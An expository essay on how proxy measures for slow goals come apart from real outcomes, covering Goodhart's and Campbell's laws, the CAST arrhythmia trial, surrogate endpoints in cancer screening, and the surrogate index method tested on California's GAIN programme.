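# How proxy measures of slow goals come apart from real outcomes

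## What is a proxy, and why are slow goals scored by one?

A slow goal is one whose result comes in long after people must make the decisions that affect it. A primary school that wants its pupils to do well as adults has such a goal. Its ten-year-olds will not have careers or families for another fifteen or twenty years, but the head teacher has to decide this summer which teachers to promote and which reading scheme to keep. So she looks at something that exists now, most likely the pupils' test scores.

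The *outcome* is the result that people value for its own sake, in this case how the pupils' lives turn out. A *proxy* is anything they measure in place of the outcome because it is quicker, cheaper or easier to observe, such as test scores, attendance or an inspector's impression of a lesson. A *metric* is a numerical proxy that people use to compare or decide. A metric becomes a *target* once somebody ties rewards, penalties or choices to it. For example, class averages become a target when the head announces that the teachers with the best averages will be promoted, even if the test itself stays the same.

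Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper on when proxies do harm, distinguishes a "subset" proxy, which counts only some of the things that make up the value, from a "correlated" proxy, which measures something else that tends to go along with the value. If the school cared only about what pupils learn this year, an arithmetic test would be a subset proxy, since arithmetic is part of what they learn. As a measure of the pupils' adult lives, the same test is a correlated proxy, because no part of those lives has happened yet. Proxies for slow goals are mostly of the correlated kind, so their usefulness depends on how closely the early measurement tracks the later outcome.

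### Why not wait for the outcome?

People use proxies for slow goals partly because the real outcomes take too long to arrive. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, lists immediacy among the properties that a metric generally needs, because people can act on quick feedback and learn from it what the organisation expects of them. If a teacher's results take twenty years to arrive, the teacher may have retired by then. Measuring the real outcomes is also expensive, because somebody would have to trace every former pupil through house moves and name changes.

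Even a patient school with a large budget would also struggle to separate one teacher's effect from everything else that happens to a pupil. By the age of thirty, a former pupil has been through secondary school and a job market, and perhaps an illness or a divorce, all of which affect her income. One teacher's contribution in one year is small by comparison, so even a perfect record of the pupil's adult life would be nearly useless for judging that teacher. Fewer other influences come between the teaching and a test at the end of the school year.

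Some of what the school wants also has no agreed measure. Manheim lists life satisfaction, fitness for the future job market, intellectual curiosity and informed citizenship as things people want from education. He says these aims often conflict and that the people who set priorities seldom discuss them. Citing work by Caplan, he also reports that grades and even college completion correlate poorly with the long-term results. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines an indicator, in the technical sense, as statistics that stand in for something not directly measurable. When the school adopts a test for this reason, it gets an early reading and also decides what the school is for, possibly without anyone having debated the question.

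Going without a measure also causes problems. The head will still promote somebody, based on seniority, her own impression, or which parents complain. Without a written record, nobody can check that judgement later. A failing reading scheme could stay in use until its first pupils are grown up. The American Interest's *The Costs of Accountability* (2015) calls measuring performance "intrinsically desirable" provided that what is measured is a reasonable proxy for what is intended, and gives hospital infection rates and airlines' on-time arrivals as examples of useful measures.

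Those are easy cases, though. An infection appears within days and is bad in itself, so the hospital's metric is very nearly the outcome. The school's test scores are further from its real goal, so success with infections or late flights is weak evidence that it can trust them. The American Interest similarly warns that measurement schemes often seem to work because they target the easiest improvements.

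### Some statistical terms

Saying how good a proxy is requires a few tools from statistics. The numbers in this part are invented. Suppose the school's test is scored out of 100 and the average pupil scores 60.

The *standard deviation* measures how widely the pupils' scores spread around that average. If it is 15 points and the scores have the usual bell shape, about two thirds of pupils score between 45 and 75. Researchers often express differences in standard deviations to compare results from tests with different scales. On this test, a 3-point gain is a fifth of a standard deviation.

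*Correlation* describes how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, both rise together exactly along a line, and at −1, one falls exactly along a line as the other rises. At 0, a straight line through the data doesn't help predict one from the other. If scores at age ten had a correlation of 0.5 with earnings at thirty, pupils who scored one standard deviation above the average would earn, on average, half a standard deviation above the average, though individual earnings would vary widely around that figure. Because this correlation comes from observing pupils, it doesn't show what would happen to their earnings if the school raised their scores, which is harder to find out.

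The *standard error* is how far an average is likely to be off because it rests on a limited number of cases. For a simple average, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases. If the standard deviation is 15 points, a class of 25 has a standard error of 15 divided by 5, or 3 points, so a teacher whose class averages 3 points above the school may well just have had a lucky intake. With 2,500 pupils, the standard error would drop to 0.3. The standard error covers only chance error, so testing more children makes the average more precise but doesn't correct a test that measures the wrong thing.

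A *treatment effect* is the difference an action makes to a quantity, compared with what would have happened without the action. Nobody can observe the same pupil both with and without the new reading scheme, so researchers compare groups. In a *randomised trial*, they choose at random which pupils get the scheme. The two groups initially differ only by chance, so a later gap between their averages estimates the treatment effect, with a standard error that measures the estimate's uncertainty.

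The reading scheme has a treatment effect on this summer's scores and another on the pupils' adult lives. The head wants to know the effect on their lives, but a trial that ends in July measures only the effect on scores. The two effects may differ in size, or even in sign.

### Goodhart, Kerr, Campbell and Strathern

Within about ten years, writers in several fields published the suspicion that using a score can make it a worse measure. The idea is now named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who was writing about the money supply. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of a paper he gave in 1975, starts from the new approach to monetary management that the British authorities adopted in 1971 and had trouble operating. His later account, reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), explains that central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly,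 so they began to set targets for the quantity of money, which was more manageable. Each country picked the definition of money that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart said that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". He meant it as a humorous aside. In an interview that Radix UK's *Big data* quotes, he says he is better known for this throwaway line than for perhaps hundreds of serious articles.

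Goodhart's claim is narrower than people often assume. It says only that a relationship between two quantities tends to collapse. A central bank could count the money perfectly before and after the collapse and still find that the count no longer predicted inflation. The claim does not require anyone to cheat or the final goal to suffer. Goodhart's later account does allow for cheating, because people being controlled have a reason to adjust their behaviour to the target, and authorities that have set a target like to be able to claim success.

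His evidence was also thin. He called it "just some limited empirical observation". Part of the pattern would have appeared without any pressure. A country that picks the steadiest of several relationships has probably picked one that was steady partly by luck, so it should expect that relationship to weaken more than those it passed over. The chosen aggregates did break down worst, but that fits both this explanation and Goodhart's.

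He has kept to the original wording, which Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) quote in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* and build a model around. In the model, a statistician fits a prediction formula to unmanipulated data and publishes it. Later applicants then alter their own figures to get a better prediction, at some cost to themselves. If the statistician keeps using the old formula, its predictions will be too high. But if she knows what the alterations cost, she can work out how far applicants will go and correct the formula, so the regularity that collapsed under pressure can be repaired, at least in this model.

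Steven Kerr, an American management scholar, made a different complaint in the same year, in an article on the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. He argued that organisations often reward one kind of behaviour while wanting another. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but promote people for their research. This problem can occur without any statistical relationship breaking down, because the reward was for the wrong behaviour from the start. A school makes the same mistake if it hopes for curious pupils but promotes the teachers with the quietest classrooms.

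Rewarding one thing while hoping for another may not always be a mistake. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that seemingly inconsistent rewards can be a sensible way to do so. A head teacher might reward test results because parents insist on them, and rely on her teachers' professional pride for the rest of what she wants. So a gap between what an organisation says it wants and what it rewards is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show that the reward is a mistake.

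Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who studied how to evaluate public programmes, probably got there before either of them. Versions of his law go back to 1969, and Manheim too gives him priority over Goodhart. By the mid-1970s, Campbell was arguing that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second effect goes well beyond Goodhart's law, because it damages the thing being measured as well as the number. In schools, Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that once scores become the goal of teaching, they lose that value and distort the teaching too.

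Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one anecdote, he compared vote counts with the census in Chicago. Vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any, yet people trusted the census and distrusted the vote counts. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census to decide much.

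The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came last. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities, condensing a formulation that Keith Hoskin had published the year before. In her example, the more everyone expects students to reach an upper-second-class degree, the less the degree class helps to tell one student from another.

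Her sentence is easy to remember partly because it leaves so much out. It omits Goodhart's "tend to" and his statistical relationship, as well as Campbell's point that the more a measure is used, the more it is corrupted. Read literally, it would mean that no target is a good measure, which is a broader claim than Goodhart's observations or Campbell's anecdotes can support.

### Four ways for a proxy to come apart from its goal

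Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sorted the failures that people had come to file under Goodhart's name into four types, according to what breaks the relationship between proxy and goal. For the school they look like this:

- *Regressional*: the class with the top score usually had some luck as well as good teaching, so a head who picks the top class picks some luck too.
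- *Extremal*: higher scores go with better prospects among ordinary classes, but a class that has done nothing except drill for the test may lie outside the range where anyone observed that.
- *Causal*: the school teaches test technique, which lifts the scores without changing whatever it was that made high scorers do well later.
- *Adversarial*: teachers who want promotion for themselves encourage the weakest pupils to stay at home on the day of the test.

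The types often occur together, and the same act can fall under different ones. Manheim and Garrabrant count a teacher who alters grades as a causal case if the teacher also uses the grades to guide decisions, and as an adversarial case if the teacher answers to someone else. The regressional and extremal types require only *selection pressure*, meaning how strongly people choose or alter options for the sake of their score. A head teacher who picks from a ranked list applies some selection pressure, even if nobody interferes with the pupils or the test.

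Assessments of how serious each type is differ partly in emphasis. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional type as seemingly the easiest to beat and the extremal type as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply once selection leaves the familiar range. But Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional type cannot be avoided. Both can be true. The head can mark down every outstanding score by the amount that luck usually contributes, but she cannot tell how much luck contributed to this particular class's score. More recent work, including *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), has tried to develop a more general mathematical account of the law, without assuming that a proxy's error is independent of the goal.

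Using a proxy can still improve the outcome even when the relationship between them is broken. A head who promotes the teacher with the luckiest class will probably still do better than if she had chosen at random, but by less than she would expect from the scores. Neth, following earlier writers, reserves the term *proxy failure* for the more serious case, in which raising the proxy eventually makes the outcome worse. His example is a university department that judges its research by counting publications. At first the count and the quality of the research rise together. But time is limited, and eventually the members publish many variations of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

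## Why can a signal that predicts the outcome mislead about what improves it?

The publication count in Neth's university department failed as a proxy because people worked to raise it. A proxy can also fail when nobody games it, even while it still predicts the outcome. In a standard example from heart medicine, doctors in the 1980s used drugs to suppress a warning sign, and the drugs raised the death rate.

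### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have survived a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, which start in the heart's lower chambers and come too early. By the 1980s, several studies had found that patients with more extra beats were more likely to die. Maloney's 1989 editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, notes that this was true regardless of how well the heart was pumping. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a plausible mechanism, which is that an extra beat can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. So it seemed that suppressing the extra beats could prevent some of the deaths.

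Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, were good at suppressing extra heartbeats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both for more serious rhythm problems, but doctors also prescribed them for harmless-looking extra beats, and by 1989 the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them. Nobody had shown that suppressing the beats saved lives, so the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out.

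*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the sponsor's summary, describes how the investigators chose patients. Each patient wore a portable heart recorder for at least 18 hours and had to show six or more extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. The heart had to pump out no more than 55 per cent of the blood in its main chamber at each beat, or 40 per cent if the patient's heart attack was more than 90 days old. Doctors then tried the drugs openly on each patient. Patients continued in the trial only if they tolerated a drug and their extra beats fell by at least 80 per cent on it. By the end of March 1989, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this open stage and 1,727 had passed it. The investigators then randomly assigned each patient who passed to the drug that had worked or to a placebo, without telling patients or doctors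 which.

This procedure favoured the drugs because it removed the people who couldn't tolerate them or didn't respond. The treatment had already improved the proxy in every patient who remained.

In April 1989, after the trial's safety board reviewed the deaths so far, the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide. In the final count, reported by NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients on one of the two drugs (8.3 per cent) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The gap is about four times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators stopped that part early too, because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit looked unlikely.

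The extra beats still helped predict who would die. Patients whose beats were easy to suppress had fewer arrhythmic deaths than those whose beats were hard to suppress, even after statistical adjustment for other differences. Without a placebo group, a doctor would have seen that patients who responded to a drug did comparatively well, and might reasonably have credited the drug.

### Prentice's criterion

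A *surrogate* is a proxy that people use to infer a treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the proxy. In 1989, the year of CAST's first results, the biostatistician Ross Prentice published a condition under which such an inference is safe. Write A for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome. Besides requiring that S be related to Y, Prentice required that, given the surrogate, treatment and outcome are independent:

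P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

In CAST, this would mean that once a doctor knows how many extra heartbeats a patient has, knowing whether the patient takes encainide or a placebo doesn't help the doctor estimate the patient's chance of dying.

Some invented figures show why the condition is useful. Suppose 10 per cent of patients with many extra beats die within a year, compared with 4 per cent of patients with few, and a drug raises the share of patients with few from 20 to 80 per cent. If the condition holds, these death rates apply with or without the drug. The overall death rate is then 8.8 per cent without the drug (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4) and 5.2 per cent with it (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4), so researchers could calculate the benefit without waiting to count deaths. If risk rose with extra beats whatever the treatment, CAST's drugs would have reduced deaths by removing extra beats. They increased deaths,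 so they violated the condition.

Checking the condition requires data on the outcome, which the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary. Researchers have to run at least one long trial, and its result applies to a new treatment only if that treatment works in the same way. Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026), in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, add that researchers seldom use Prentice's criteria, partly because testing them means comparing patients by something that happened after randomisation. Patients who have few extra heartbeats because of a drug may differ from patients who would have few without it.

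### How the treatment, the signal and the outcome can be connected

The condition holds if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate and nothing else influences both the surrogate and the outcome. A reading scheme would meet these requirements if it changed pupils' adult lives only by making them better readers by July, the test measured reading well, and nothing about the pupils affected both their July reading and their later lives. The last requirement is plainly unrealistic. In *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, a paper on predicting the long-term effects of online experiments, Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024) describe the two ways these requirements can fail.

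One reason is that a treatment can also affect the outcome without acting through the signal. An anti-arrhythmic drug can itself provoke a dangerous rhythm. Maloney mentions that it may turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rapid rhythm, or make fibrillation easier to set off when the heart muscle is short of blood. The exact mechanism in CAST was unknown when the results came out, but *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* later reported that researchers attributed the extra deaths to scarring and to areas of heart muscle that still had a poor blood supply. Effects that bypass the signal can also be beneficial. According to Maloney, beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, improved survival after a heart attack in a way that seemed unrelated to suppressing extra beats. A committee that ranked drugs by how many extra beats they removed could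 therefore have put encainide above a drug that saved lives.

Measuring several early signals instead of one may catch more of these side paths. This is the idea behind the surrogate index, which predicts the late outcome from a set of early measurements. But extra measurements don't necessarily help with the other problem, a common cause that drives both the surrogate and the outcome. Bibaut and colleagues at Netflix give the example of subscribers' free time. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions, so analysts who ignore free time overestimate how much an increase in viewing will improve retention.

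A common cause of the surrogate and the outcome breaks Prentice's condition even if the treatment works entirely through the surrogate. Suppose two subscribers both watch ten hours a week, but only the first has a new feature that adds two hours to everybody's viewing. Without it she would watch eight hours, so she probably has less free time than the second subscriber and is more likely to cancel. Among people with equal viewing, then, having the feature predicts cancellation. An analyst could conclude that the feature drives people away, even though all it does is add viewing.

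In CAST, heart damage could have been a common cause, as free time is here. A badly scarred heart may produce more extra beats and also be more likely to stop. If so, the extra beats would predict death but do little to cause it, and suppressing them would do little good even with a drug that had no side effects. The trial doesn't separate this explanation from the drugs' own toxicity, and they may both be correct.

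### How average use can rise while users leave

A treatment can improve a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. Bibaut and colleagues describe how it might happen on a subscription service, illustrated here with made-up numbers.

A service has 1,000 users. Of these, 800 are loyal, and 95 per cent of them will still subscribe in a year. The other 200 are wavering, and half of them will stay. The company redesigns its home page around the programmes that its keenest viewers like. Loyal users watch two hours more each week and stay at the same rate. Wavering users find less that interests them and watch an hour less, and their retention falls from 50 to 40 per cent.

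| | Users | Change in weekly use | Retained, old page | Retained, new page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 800 | +2 hours | 760 | 760 |
| Wavering | 200 | −1 hour | 100 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | +1.4 hours on average | 860 | 840 |

Average use rises by 1.4 hours, but the company loses 20 subscribers, because the extra hours go to people who were staying anyway and the lost hours come from people whose decision to stay depended on them. No user in the example becomes more likely to leave as a result of watching more.

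The company could not have seen this problem in its past data. Suppose loyal users watched ten hours a week under the old page and wavering users four. An analyst comparing them would find that six more hours of viewing went with 45 points more retention, or 7.5 points an hour, and would predict that another 1.4 hours should save about 105 subscribers. The correlation between a user's viewing and whether that user stays is about 0.52 under the old page and 0.60 under the new one, because the two groups have moved further apart. So viewing time has become a better predictor of whether each user stays, even though the prediction based on it was wrong about the redesign.

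Splitting the results by type of user would reveal the problem if the company knew which split to make. In a real experiment, it may not know which users are considering leaving until they have left.

### Predicting patients and predicting trials

Medical statisticians distinguish two senses in which a signal can predict an outcome. *Individual-level surrogacy* means that the signal predicts each person's outcome. For example, patients with more extra heartbeats die more often, and viewers who watch more stay longer. *Trial-level surrogacy* means that a treatment's effect on the signal predicts its effect on the outcome. Researchers can study individual-level surrogacy by following one group of people, but to study trial-level surrogacy they need many trials that measured both the signal and the outcome. Each trial provides one data point, which pairs the treatment's effect on the signal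 with its effect on the outcome.

People choosing a treatment need the trial-level correlation, which is between treatments' effects on the surrogate and their effects on the outcome. *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011), from Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), proposes thresholds for it. A surrogate counts as valid if the correlation is at least 0.85 and the study that found it is highly reliable, and as invalid if the correlation is 0.7 or below. In between, its validity is unclear. The thresholds are stricter than they look because they apply to the ends of the estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval. As van de Weerdt, Duits and colleagues (2026) restate them in *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, the lower end must be at least 0.85 for a surrogate to pass, and the upper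 end must be no higher than 0.7 for it to fail. With ten trials, an estimated correlation of 0.9 has an interval that extends down to about 0.62, so the surrogate's validity would be unclear.

In unclear cases, IQWiG also allows the use of the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which one can infer, with enough certainty, some effect on the outcome. A drug that shrinks tumours by a large amount might exceed this threshold even if tumour shrinkage is generally a mediocre predictor of the outcome.

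Few surrogates have met the standard. When IQWiG reviewed studies of colon and breast cancer, it found it mostly unclear whether tumour measurements were valid surrogates for survival. The standard may also be too hard to meet for new treatments, which have few trials. Buch and Schönstein (2025), in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, simulated a surrogate with a true correlation of 0.85. With five trials of 1,000 patients each and a treatment that cut the risk of death by 30 per cent, the surrogate passed by the threshold-effect route only about 40 per cent of the time, and less often by the correlation route. Buch and Schönstein work for a drug company, which would gain from looser rules, but the scarcity of trials is a real problem.

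A more basic objection is that correlation across trials may not measure whether a surrogate is valid. Sasieni and colleagues simulated cancer screening trials, using the stage at which doctors diagnose a cancer as the surrogate for death from it. In one set of simulations, all the benefit of screening came through earlier diagnosis, so stage was a perfect surrogate. The correlation between screening's effects on stage and on deaths still averaged only 0.61, largely because deaths from any one cancer are rare and each trial's result is noisy. IQWiG's rule would put that correlation on the side of invalidity. In another set, screening moved cancers to an earlier stage without preventing any deaths, so stage was worthless as a surrogate, yet the correlation averaged 0.41. It was above zero because chance sometimes puts more people with dangerous cancers into one arm of a trial, which raises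 both late diagnoses and deaths in that arm.

They also imagine a group of otherwise similar trials of an effective screening test that differ in how many people attend. The trials with higher attendance save more lives, so attendance correlates almost perfectly with lives saved. Then, in a new trial, nearly everyone attends, but screening saves nobody because the hospitals are too overstretched to diagnose any patient before symptoms appear. A strong correlation across past trials is therefore reassuring only as long as the steps between signal and outcome stay the same.

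IQWiG similarly warns that a surrogate that is valid for one disease or treatment may not be valid for another. Evidence that a surrogate failed can also be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that guidelines extended CAST's result to kinds of heart disease that the trial never studied.

### Cancer stage as a stand-in for death

Doctors classify most cancers from stage I, when the cancer is small and confined to one organ, to stage IV, when it has spread to distant parts of the body. Stage is an excellent individual-level surrogate, since patients diagnosed at a late stage are much more likely to die. There is also a causal reason to use it, because screening is supposed to save lives by finding cancers earlier, and an earlier stage at diagnosis is the first visible sign of earlier detection.

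NHS-Galleri, the first randomised trial of a blood test for many cancers at once, relied on this reasoning. The test looks for chemical patterns in fragments of DNA that tumours shed into the blood. About 142,000 volunteers aged 50 to 77 in England gave blood three times over two years. The researchers tested the samples from half of them and stored the rest, and everyone continued their usual screening. The main measure was the number of people diagnosed at stage III or IV. Measuring deaths instead would have taken at least ten years, according to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?*.

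The trial missed its main goal. Gibbs (2026), in *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial*, reports that late-stage diagnoses (stages III and IV combined) did not differ between the groups. Stage IV diagnoses alone fell. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports that, in the twelve cancers the researchers had chosen in advance, stage IV diagnoses fell by 14 per cent over the whole trial, while stage I to III diagnoses rose by 19 per cent. The fall grew with each round of testing, from 9 per cent to 22 and then 26, according to the trial's own NHS-Galleri statement.

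Charles Swanton, one of the trial's leaders, defends the result by arguing that stage IV matters most. For many cancers the outlook is far worse at stage IV than at any earlier stage, and the researchers had named stage IV as a secondary goal before they saw the data. His argument has some force, because a patient whose cancer is found at stage III instead of stage IV may gain a real chance of a cure without changing a measure that combines the two stages. The NHS-Galleri statement also reports more stage III cancers in the tested group, especially in the first round, as one would expect if the test were catching some cancers shortly before they reached stage IV. But the same pattern would appear if the test were only finding stage III cancers that the other group had yet to discover. The researchers plan to repeat the analysis with another 12 months of data, which should help show which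 explanation is right.

Critics point out that the trial missed the main goal it had set. The McGill Office for Science and Society notes that the shift between stages was a trend that did not reach statistical significance, and stresses that nobody yet knows whether the test saves lives. An FDA advisory committee split over whether to recommend the test. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*, reports that the accompanying editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* judged it not ready for population-wide screening. That seems right on the evidence so far. When a trial misses its main goal, a good result on a secondary one is a reason to keep following the patients, but a weak basis for screening a whole country.

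Even a clear fall in late-stage cancer would not have shown how many deaths the test prevented, because a tumour's biology can affect both whether the test detects it and whether it kills. Aggressive tumours may shed more DNA and also kill more often at any given stage. If so, the test would tend to find the deadlier early cancers, and the usual survival figures for their stage would be too high. Sasieni and colleagues consider this likely for DNA-based tests and say that stage alone would then overstate the lives saved. They suggest checking by running the blood test on unscreened patients at diagnosis and seeing whether those who test positive die sooner than others at the same stage. Before the results came out, *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* had modelled the trial and estimated that a fall in late-stage cancers of anywhere from 6 to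 23 per cent would go with a fall in cancer deaths of only 6 to 9 per cent, so in that model a much larger effect on stage need not mean a much larger effect on deaths.

In the UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS), whose long-term findings were published in 2021, screening reduced the number of stage IV diagnoses but did not reduce deaths from ovarian cancer. Many people take this as proof that stage is a poor surrogate for mortality.

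Sasieni and colleagues disagree. The stage IV finding came from an analysis that the researchers chose after seeing the data, so it may be partly luck. Far more people also receive a late-stage diagnosis than die during a trial, which makes an effect on stage easier to detect. In their simulations of ovarian screening, which assumed that screening worked and that stage was a perfect surrogate for death, a trial detected the effect on stage 80 per cent of the time and the effect on deaths only 47 per cent of the time. A trial like UKCTOCS could therefore quite easily find an effect on stage and miss the effect on deaths. The statistical point is sound, although Sasieni has an interest in stage being accepted as a surrogate, because he is the lead statistician of NHS-Galleri and a paid adviser to GRAIL, which makes its test.

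UKCTOCS, the ovarian cancer screening trial, found fewer stage IV cancers but no fewer deaths. The trial may have been too small to detect a reduction in deaths, so its result doesn't rule out stage as a useful proxy, but it gives no reason to rely on stage either. NHS-Galleri has so far reported fewer stage IV cancers and no data on deaths. Its researchers expect to look at cancer deaths in a few years. If they find no clear reduction, they will also struggle to tell whether the test doesn't save lives or the trial was too small to show that it does.

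## How well do early signals forecast late effects?

Researchers seldom find out whether an early result forecast the late one. Chen and Ritzwoller cite a review of randomised trials in development economics, which found that only a small proportion measured long-term effects. Another review, of trials in early childhood education, found only one that reported long-term effects on employment. For all the other programmes, people have to decide what to keep based on measurements from the first few years.

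NHS-Galleri's main measure was a single early signal, the number of late-stage cancers. Trials of social programmes usually record several signals, which may change in different directions. For example, smaller classes might raise maths scores, leave reading unchanged and lower attendance. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Surrogate Index* that researchers often play down early results that aren't statistically significant and judge the importance of the rest informally. Their method instead weights the signals using data from people whose late outcomes are already known.

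### The surrogate index, step by step

The method needs two sets of records. The trial's records show who received the treatment and what their early measurements were, but they stop before the late outcome. A second set covers other people, whom somebody followed for long enough to see the outcome. It includes the same early measurements but doesn't show who, if anyone, received the treatment. The researcher then takes three steps:

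1. In the second set of records, fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements and from background characteristics such as age.
2. Apply the formula to everyone in the trial. Each person's predicted late outcome is the *surrogate index*.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average prediction in the treated group. The difference is the estimated late effect.

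In symbols, if S stands for the early measurements, X for the background characteristics and Y for the late outcome, the index is

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

which is the average late outcome, in the second set of records, of people with early measurements s and background x.

The formula is often linear, which means that it multiplies each early measurement by a regression weight and adds up the results. In that case, a researcher can get the late effect directly from the trial's early effects:

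late effect = (weight 1 × early effect 1) + (weight 2 × early effect 2) + …

Suppose a school system tests smaller classes and wants to know how many more pupils will finish secondary school. In its old records (the numbers here are invented), among pupils with equal reading scores, the percentage who finish is 0.5 points higher for each extra point in maths. Among pupils with equal maths scores, it is 1 point higher for each extra point in reading. If the smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 1, the estimated late effect is (0.5 × 4) + (1 × 1), or 3 percentage points.

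### Three assumptions

The estimate equals the true average effect if three assumptions hold:

- *Unconfoundedness*: once the researcher has adjusted for background characteristics, the people who received the treatment don't differ systematically from those who didn't. Random assignment ensures this.
- *Surrogacy*: among people in the trial with the same early measurements and background, knowing who received the treatment doesn't help to predict the late outcome. This is Prentice's condition, applied to a whole set of early measurements.
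- *Comparability*: people with the same early measurements and background have the same pattern of late outcomes in both sets of records.

Athey and colleagues illustrate the advantage of using several measurements with the example of a company that wants to know whether an advert will lead to purchases. In its past data, from informative adverts, people who clicked were more likely to buy. A clickbait advert would get plenty of clicks without interesting anyone in the product, so an index based on clicks alone would overestimate purchases. Adding time spent on the website would correct some of the error, because people misled by clickbait probably leave quickly.

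Even several early measurements may give a poor forecast if the treatment changes them for people who are not typical of those with the same results. In the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, the economist David McKenzie imagines a wage subsidy for young women in Jordan, where he has studied such subsidies. Some of the women would always work, some never would, and some would work only with the subsidy. Social security records would show that women who work at 23 are much more likely to be working at 30, because most of them would always work. An index based on those records would therefore predict a lasting gain, even though the subsidy raises employment at 23 only among women who will stop when it ends. McKenzie would have more confidence in an index that also included hours, wages, attitudes to future work, and measurements taken after the subsidy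 had ended.

Testing surrogacy requires the trial's own late outcomes, as it does with a single surrogate. The method's two sets of records can't replace them, because the trial's records include who received the treatment but not their late outcomes, and the other records include late outcomes but not who received the treatment.

An index that misses one of the ways a treatment helps will tend to underestimate the long-term effect. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes how an index can also overestimate it. Suppose schools in the old records gave extra teaching to pupils who read well at ten, and this raised their later earnings. A regression would attribute the whole gain to their reading scores. A new reading scheme would then appear to raise earnings by more than it does, unless its pupils also received the extra teaching.

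Hidden common causes are another source of error. Hung and Chen (2026) report in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* that unobserved differences between people bias the standard index in some analyses of Job Corps, an American training programme. They get closer to the programme's actual trial results by using other measurements as indirect evidence of those differences. For example, test scores from before the training may indicate ability. Their correction still assumes that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measurements.

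### Job training in California

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a programme whose long-term effect was already known. California introduced Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN) in the 1980s to help welfare recipients find work, and the research organisation MDRC ran a randomised trial of it. In Riverside county, where staff encouraged people to take any job they could find, 4,405 people entered the programme and 1,040 formed the control group. Researchers followed both groups through unemployment insurance records for nine years (36 quarters). The programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that period, with a standard error of 1.2.

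Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's late results to see whether they could have known this sooner. Their second set of records covered 13,725 people from the trial's sites in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and they ignored which of these people had been in the programme. They built the index from each person's employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters, then compared it with a simple extrapolation, which assumes that the average effect so far will last for all nine years.

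| Quarters of data | Simple extrapolation (points) | Surrogate index (points) | Standard error of index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 0.9 |

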